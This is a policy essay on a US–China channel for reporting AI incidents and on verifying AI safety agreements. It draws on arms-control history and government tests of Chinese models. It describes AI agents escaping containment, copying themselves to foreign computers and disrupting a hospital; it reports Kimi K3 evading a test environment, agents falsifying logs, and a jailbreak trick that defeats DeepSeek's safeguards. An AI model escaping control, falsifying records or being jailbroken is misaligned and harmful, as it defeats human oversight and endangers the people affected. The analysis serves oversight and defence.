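The short *Proposing* paper is the only one of the four with numerical thresholds. It would require a report when an incident kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs over $200,000, or disrupts critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Numbers are easier to apply than a phrase such as "large-scale", but under these thresholds a faulty trading program that loses $250,000 would have to be reported, while an agent that has quietly copied itself to 50 foreign computers would not. Loss of control across a border should be enough by itself to require a report. Gomez and Machado add, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that somebody must have the data to show that a threshold has been crossed.

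Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* reports that Bessent and He Lifeng discussed the channel in September, and that China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, had worked on the idea in the spring. In mid-November the channel was not yet operational and senior officials were still contacting each other directly, according to a Reuters report carried in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). As possible hosts, these officials can reach both presidents quickly, but a finance ministry does not monitor computer networks overnight.

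The State Department already runs a round-the-clock centre that exchanges notifications with Moscow about missiles and nuclear forces, so it would be a good place for the American desk, with CAISI supplying technical staff. The Cyberspace Administration should probably answer messages for China, because it supervises the developers and has access to the leadership, while the Foreign Ministry handles the diplomacy. Bessent and He could receive copies of the most serious notices. Asia Society warns that support from leaders alone "produces a channel rather than a process", and this division of work would at least give particular people specific tasks when a message arrives.

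### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an AI agent being tested at a laboratory in Shenzhen gets onto the open internet at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. Two hours later, late on Monday evening in Ohio, a hospital loses the computers that schedule surgery and release drugs. The same procedure would apply if an American agent disrupted a hospital in China.

**Detection.** The hospital knows that its systems have failed but not why, and calls the federal cybersecurity agency. The laboratory has noticed strange outgoing traffic but doesn't know about the hospital. If the laboratory reports the traffic first, the Cyberspace Administration sends a notice. If American analysts first trace the intrusion to a server the laboratory rents, the State Department sends a query with the server's address and the time of the intrusion.

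The Chinese desk should send a first notice within an hour of the laboratory's report, without waiting to learn what went wrong. It needs to report only that an AI agent has escaped, that as far as the laboratory knows nobody ordered it to enter American systems, which addresses the agent has contacted, whether the laboratory can still stop it, and when the desk will send its next message. The American desk acknowledges the notice within 15 minutes and warns the cybersecurity agency.

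**Facts shared and withheld.** Each side then sends what the other needs to end the damage, from a list that lawyers in both countries have approved in advance:

| | Shared | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory | Accounts and addresses the agent used, signs of its presence, whether it can copy itself, the name of the flawed software | The model's weights, its training data, the prompts of the test, working attack code |
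| American hospital and agencies | Type of system affected, times, files the agent left behind, whether the remedy worked | Patient records, a map of the network, how intelligence agencies traced the traffic |

The name of the flawed software is the hardest item to handle. The hospital needs it to repair its systems, but another attacker who learned it could exploit the same flaw elsewhere. The two desks should tell the software's maker at the same time and keep the name out of public statements until a fix exists.

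**Follow-up.** While the agent is active, the desks exchange messages every four hours, even when there is no news. If the laboratory finds its first notice was wrong, it sends a correction under the same incident number. Europe's voluntary code of practice for large AI models has a suitable schedule for the slower work afterwards. As the Future of Life Institute describes it, developers send updates every four weeks until they resolve a serious incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

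The incident ends when the laboratory has shut down every known copy, the hospital has run normally for two weeks, and neither side has seen the agent elsewhere. The final report records what happened, what the laboratory changed, and anything the two sides still disagree about. Claims for compensation go to diplomats or courts.

### False reports, blame, spying and silence

Most false reports would be honest mistakes. Suppose one country's laboratories have 200 suspected escapes a year, of which 4 cross the border. If the duty desk passes on all of them, only 2 per cent of its notices will be true, and the other side will soon stop reading them. A quick check by a second engineer might let through nine in ten real cases and one in twenty false alarms. The desk would then send about 13 notices a year, roughly a quarter of them true, but it would hold back one real case in ten. It should therefore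 send a doubtful case at once, labelled "unconfirmed", whenever holding back a real one could lead to deaths.

A government could also lie and report a deliberate attack as an accident. The channel can't prevent this, and checking the claim requires separate verification. But the government would still have to supply addresses and times, which American engineers will compare with the hospital's records. The hospital should keep defending itself regardless of the notice.

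Fear of blame may keep a laboratory from reporting an incident. Promising immunity would be a mistake, because it would encourage the risk-taking that critics of safety measures warn about. A narrower rule is enough. A notice does not count as an admission that the state was responsible, and neither government publishes it without the other's consent. Each government can also punish its own laboratories more heavily for hiding an incident than for having one. A senator could still demand sanctions, but would have a weaker case against a company that warned an affected hospital within the hour.

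Either side could use the channel to gather intelligence. A notice shows what a laboratory's agents can do, and a query shows how well the sender can trace an intrusion. A hostile intelligence service might invent a query just to see the reply. The fixed form helps because the desk can easily spot and refuse a request for anything outside it, such as the test's prompts. Trump said after the September summit that a country in the lead should not "open it up", according to CBS News. A form that excludes models and methods is compatible with that position. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

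The history of the telephone lines suggests that the most likely failure is that nobody answers. Monthly test messages would expose this problem early. If a real notice goes unacknowledged for 30 minutes, the sender should try the other country's embassy, then Bessent's or He's office, and then the scientists who know each other from unofficial dialogues. The two governments could also agree in writing that neither will suspend the channel in response to a visit, a sanction or a military incident. Either might still break that promise over Taiwan. The sender should transmit the facts even if no official in the other capital is willing to reply, because engineers at the hospital can still use them to block a list of addresses.

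## Checking compliance with limited access

Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports that it has shut down an escaped agent and repaired the test environment, and an American official wants to send someone to check. A visitor who can confirm the repair can also learn how the laboratory guards its network, and perhaps what it is building next. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker.

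### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. To explain why governments don't do this, they model one state that may arm and another that watches it. Their transparency requirement is that inspectors catch cheating often enough to deter it. Their security requirement is that inspectors not learn so much that their own government would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow.

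In the model, if inspectors learned nothing of military value beyond whether the inspected state was complying, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the forbidden weapon, because the inspected state could allow enough access to make cheating hopeless.

Sometimes a state can check compliance from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Other countries were never reassured, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

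Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in some very expensive rivalries, not that it caused 40 per cent of the arming. Other scholars blame domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks object mainly because the inspections on offer are too weak. This is hard to test, since a hawk who dislikes a deal for other reasons will complain about verification too. Vaynman's later book gives politics a larger part. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that the uncertainty around a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

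The trade-off is worst for things that are small, quick to make and easily mistaken for civilian goods, or that share a building with other secrets. AI has nearly all of these traits. A model is a file, and a hospital or an army can use the same file. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) adds that governments don't want to lose the civilian uses of a technology when they limit the military ones.

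Outsiders can check compliance with some AI safety measures without access to a laboratory. For example, they can test a published model or check whether a laboratory has kept a promise to withhold weights. Checking how a laboratory isolates its agents is harder, but the laboratory can show visitors one test environment and keep them out of the rest. The trade-off between verification and secrecy is severe for any limit on what an unreleased model can do or what a training run contains, especially if the computers belong to the military.

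### How much checking is enough

Suppose a laboratory has promised to hold back any model that fails a containment test. It would gain 20 units by secretly breaking the promise, but lose 50 if discovered. If *p* is the chance of discovery, cheating is worth 20 − 50*p* on average, which is negative only when *p* is above 40 per cent.

No single check that a rival would tolerate is likely to catch enough violations to deter a laboratory. But there could be four checks, such as tests of published models, audits after incidents, a whistleblower hotline and a count of the laboratory's chips. If each independently catches 15 per cent of violations, the chance that all four miss a violation is 0.85⁴, or about 52 per cent, which leaves about a 48 per cent chance that at least one catches it. Four weak checks that reveal little sensitive information can therefore deter a laboratory even if none of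 them would do so alone.

However, the checks may all miss the same violations. Suppose half of all violations take place in a hidden data centre that none of the four checks can reach. Each check can still catch 15 per cent of the total by catching 30 per cent of the violations elsewhere. Together they catch 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, of the violations elsewhere, but that is only 38 per cent of the total, so cheating is again worth the risk. A laboratory that knows about the gap will do all its cheating in the hidden data centre, where the chance of discovery is zero.

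Coe and Vaynman's model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms, which also weaken deterrence. Suppose each independent check wrongly flags an honest laboratory 5 per cent of the time. Four checks will then flag it at least once about 19 per cent of the time. If every alarm brings the penalty of 50, an honest laboratory can expect to lose about 9 units. A cheat gains 20 and can expect to lose 24, for a net loss of 4, so cheating is now the better choice. To deter cheating, the alarm rate for cheats must exceed the rate for honest laboratories by 40 percentage points, but the difference here is only 29.

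False alarms also make governments reluctant to act. If one laboratory in ten cheats, only about 22 per cent of alarms will be genuine. Waiting for two alarms would cut the false-alarm rate to 1.4 per cent, but it would catch only 11 per cent of cheats. A single alarm is better treated as grounds for a closer look.

The penalty matters as much as the detection rate. If the penalty is 30 instead of 50, detection must exceed 67 per cent, which would take seven independent checks instead of four. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If there is only an even chance that it will act, the expected penalty falls from 50 to 25, and detection must exceed 80 per cent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*,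 expects damage to reputation to be the main penalty in an AI agreement between great powers. This might be enough to deter a company that sells abroad, but probably not a government that thinks it is about to win.

### Two bombs in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States would not ratify it without a better way to measure Soviet explosions. American officials wanted to lower a cable into a hole a few metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed indicates the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which need no access to the bomb.

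The two governments settled the argument by trying both methods. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each team spent weeks at the other's test site. The two sides agreed beforehand on what the cables could record, so that the measurements would not reveal the bomb's design. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues say the experiment helped advance arms control.

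The experiment worked because the question was narrow. Everyone knew where and when the bomb would go off, and the visitors needed a single number. That narrowness also limited what the experiment proved, since a cable beside an announced explosion does not help find a secret one. Many seismologists thought the cables were unnecessary, and they had a good case, because the private project of 1986 had already shown how much seismometers could do. But the cables addressed the objection that American officials had actually raised.

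### Visits to biological weapons sites

In September 1992, after President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open their biological sites to one another. Visits would begin with non-military sites and then extend to military ones. Western teams visited several Russian institutes in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer.

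The visits settled very little because a fermenter that grows anthrax can also grow bacteria for a vaccine, so the visitors had to guess a building's purpose from its size and layout. On an earlier visit, in January 1991, a Western team had found a steel chamber near Moscow with dents that looked like explosion damage, and the hosts blamed careless workmen for them. Western officials had known where to look mainly because a Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain in 1989.

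The United States, Britain and Russia could not agree on rules for visiting military sites, and by the mid-1990s the visits had stopped. Western inspectors never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories. Russia could have been hiding weapons work, the remains of it, or defensive research that any army would keep secret, and its refusal to admit inspectors is consistent with all three. American companies also had secrets to protect, and the drug industry later lobbied against a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the proposal in 2001.

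An inspection of a frontier AI laboratory would resemble these visits much more than the 1988 experiment, because the inspectors would be trying to work out what people intend to do with general-purpose equipment.

### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The accord provided for no inspections, but private security companies already watched their customers' networks for intruders, so the United States could judge China's conduct without access to anything in China.

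The best-known count of intrusions came from the American company FireEye in June 2016. It had recorded 262 intrusions since 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and 182 of those intrusions were into American networks. It estimated that intrusions had fallen by about 90 per cent over the previous two years.

The fall in intrusions was probably real, but much of it came too early for the accord to explain. FireEye saw a decline from the middle of 2014. In May of that year, the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking, and Xi was also reorganising the military and punishing soldiers who stole for their own gain. In the summer of 2015, Washington threatened sanctions, and intrusions fell further before the two presidents reached the accord. The accord may have confirmed a decision that Xi had already made.

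Sceptics also doubted FireEye's count because it could include only the intrusions the company detected. A switch from clumsy hackers to skilful ones would have looked like restraint. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempted intrusions at seven American companies within three weeks of the accord. Whether a theft broke the ban also depended on its purpose, and nobody can tell from a stolen file whether a spy or a competitor will read it. In November 2018, a senior official of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the accord's bounds.

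For AI, the accord suggests starting to count incidents before an agreement takes effect. If American hospitals record twelve intrusions by escaped agents in the year before a deal and three in the year after, the earlier count lets them see that recorded intrusions fell. They won't know whether this is because Chinese laboratories became more careful or because the laboratories' agents became harder to notice.

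### From published rules to training runs

The possible checks on an AI developer run from those that ask almost nothing of it to those that few states would accept.

| Check | What the developer opens | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedures | A document | In use, but few Chinese developers have detailed ones |
| Outside tests of open-weight models | Nothing beyond the published model | In use |
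| Reciprocal tests on agreed tasks | Scores, and perhaps a supervised session | Possible with existing methods, but no known American-Chinese case |
| Incident audits | Logs from a fixed period | Possible after a single incident, but without agreed rules |
| Monitoring of chips or training | Data centres and the work they do | Partly possible for large sites, otherwise mostly proposals |

Outsiders can check whether a developer follows its published procedure only if the procedure commits it to something they can observe. A promise to "take containment seriously" is too vague to check. But if a company promises not to publish the weights of any model that tries to escape in more than one trial in a thousand, anyone can run the trials on the models it publishes to see whether it kept the promise.

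### Government tests of Chinese models

American and British testers have examined several Chinese models in this way, mostly to measure their ability. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented computers. It chose nine tests in five fields before seeing any results, and two of the tests were not fully public. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. On a well-known public programming test the model scored 74 per cent against 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on CAISI's private one it scored 44 against 78. The gap may be wider on the private test because DeepSeek trained its model on material close to the public test, or because the private test separates strong models better.

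Other measurements of the same model differ. DeepSeek's technical paper puts the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking and gives a gap of four to seven months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. CAISI also showed the American lead growing, but an independent index cited in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* shows that it has stayed roughly constant. If an agreement applied only to models within six months of the frontier, whether it covered DeepSeek's model would depend on who measured the gap.

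The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, and its parent department has given some grounds for this. When CAISI published tests of earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". The tests were more useful than his summary. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. That result bears much more directly on safety than a gap in months.

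In July 2026 the two governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi scored 32 per cent, against an average of 76 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never gained full control of its target, whereas the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

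The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over required 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The testers also warn that the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way through. They had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, while Kimi's were on and did not stop it from attacking.

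Chinese officials and companies do not seem to have answered these results in any detail. Moonshot did not immediately comment when an American security company claimed that Kimi K3 had escaped one of UK AISI's test environments, according to Bloomberg's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The official replies on record concern the accusation of copying and do not dispute any test score. In September, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

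Chinese scientists could rerun the public tests, but they could not check the most damaging scores, which come from the private tests. The two countries could address this by asking a third country to hold a secret set of questions and test models from both.

### What a released model cannot show

Outsiders who test a released model learn only the minimum its developer can do. The developer may already have a stronger model, or a version of the released model that still has abilities removed before publication. Testing Moonshot's filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would reveal nothing about the similar version the company trained without the filter. Someone who tested every model Anthropic sold in March 2026 would not have discovered Mythos, which the company announced in April. Testers also cannot learn from a published model whether an earlier version escaped during training.

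Reciprocal tests could narrow this gap. Each side's developers would run the same agreed tasks on an unreleased model and publish the score along with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing about the model. If the developer later releases the weights, outsiders can use the hash to confirm that they have the same file, then rerun the tasks. This would expose a developer that had understated how often its model tried to escape. CAISI's reproduction of DeepSeek's score suggests that such reruns are practical.

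The method doesn't work for models whose weights stay private, which include most of the leading American ones and Alibaba's latest. A developer could also submit a weaker model and hide a stronger one. In these cases somebody would have to watch the test on the developer's premises, which raises the visitor's problem again.

### Audits, chips and training

An incident audit is narrower than a general inspection because it starts from an event that both sides know about. After a notice through the incident channel, auditors from a third country might receive the laboratory's logs for the 48 hours around the escape. They would compare these with records from the victim and the network companies in between, because AI agents can falsify logs, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did. They would report only whether the laboratory's account was accurate and whether its repair worked.

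*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a much stricter agreement that would ban some AI research. Several are familiar to states and regulators, such as interviews, resident inspectors and rewards for whistleblowers. An American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Others need more development. For example, an AI system might read all of a laboratory's code and report only violations, so the laboratory would not have to show its secrets to a human inspector. But inspectors would need to know that the system had read the right code every time and that nobody had tricked it. Scher also notes that no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory.

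AI chips are easier to track than ideas because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 of them for training, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments could track new chips fairly easily because so few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to track, since smugglers leave no records and armies may refuse to open their data centres. Monitors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use without learning too much about either. If neither side trusted them to do so, Barnett's last resort would be to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it.

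Small projects would escape all of these checks. Scher cites an estimate that developers produced about half of the innovations behind two well-known models with less computing power than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Large projects will also need fewer chips over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can hardly prove that every copy is gone, because the largest open models fit on a drive the size of a paperback.

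Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long monitoring could sustain a pause in frontier development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly broke it, the faster that country would catch up and the less time its rival would have to respond. In Gan's main example, that time falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. Deterrence therefore requires more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out the pause from the start. These figures describe a scenario based on assumed payoffs, not a forecast. They are also optimistic in one respect, because they leave out the danger of exposing secrets to inspectors.

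American and Chinese officials could begin at once by checking published procedures and testing open-weight models. They could try reciprocal tests and single-incident audits once they agree on rules. Nobody should sign an agreement that depends on monitoring training runs in a rival's data centres until engineers have shown that the methods work.

### Doubt, breach and refusal

Suppose American testers find that a newly published Chinese model escapes in 9 out of 1,000 trials, although its developer reported 2. The developer may have lied, or the testers may have used a different setup. CAISI should privately send the developer its method and ask for a reply within two weeks. Both should then rerun the test under the same conditions. The Americans should not suspend anything in the meantime, because most alarms at this stage will be false.

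If the second test confirms the higher figure and the Chinese developer can't explain it, Washington should find out whether the company deceived Beijing as well. It can ask the Cyberspace Administration to make the company withdraw the model from its own services and fix it, though nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If Beijing acts, the agreement is working, but if it protects the company, the American developer can suspend its matching promise. A second breach, or one that shuts down a hospital, justifies trade penalties on the company. The accusing government must also decide how much evidence to publish, since the details may show a cheat how to avoid detection next time.

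Iraq's example shows that a state may refuse inspectors even when it is not hiding a banned programme. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory is cheating. Suppose also that 90 per cent of cheats would refuse a visit, as would 60 per cent of honest laboratories with secrets to protect. A refusal then raises the chance of cheating to only about 14 per cent. Inspectors should ask what the visit would expose and offer something less revealing, such as a test in a separate building or a visit by Singaporean scientists. If, among laboratories that refused the first visit, 80 per cent of cheats but only 10 per cent of honest laboratories would also refuse this offer, a second refusal raises the chance of cheating to about 57 per cent.

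When a government loses access to an AI laboratory, it should treat the promise it was checking as unverified and stop giving anything in return for it. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The United States withheld its own data in response but kept its deployed weapons within the treaty's limits. This response was proportionate, partly because American satellites could still watch Russian missile silos. Satellites cannot observe an unreleased AI model, so a government that loses access to a laboratory has to strengthen its own defences sooner.

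A state may also want to leave an agreement altogether. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement that limits the computing power used in training, because the fastest builders have taken about that long to finish a frontier data centre. An agreement on containment tests could require less notice, since a developer needs only a few days to resume its own precautions or drop them.
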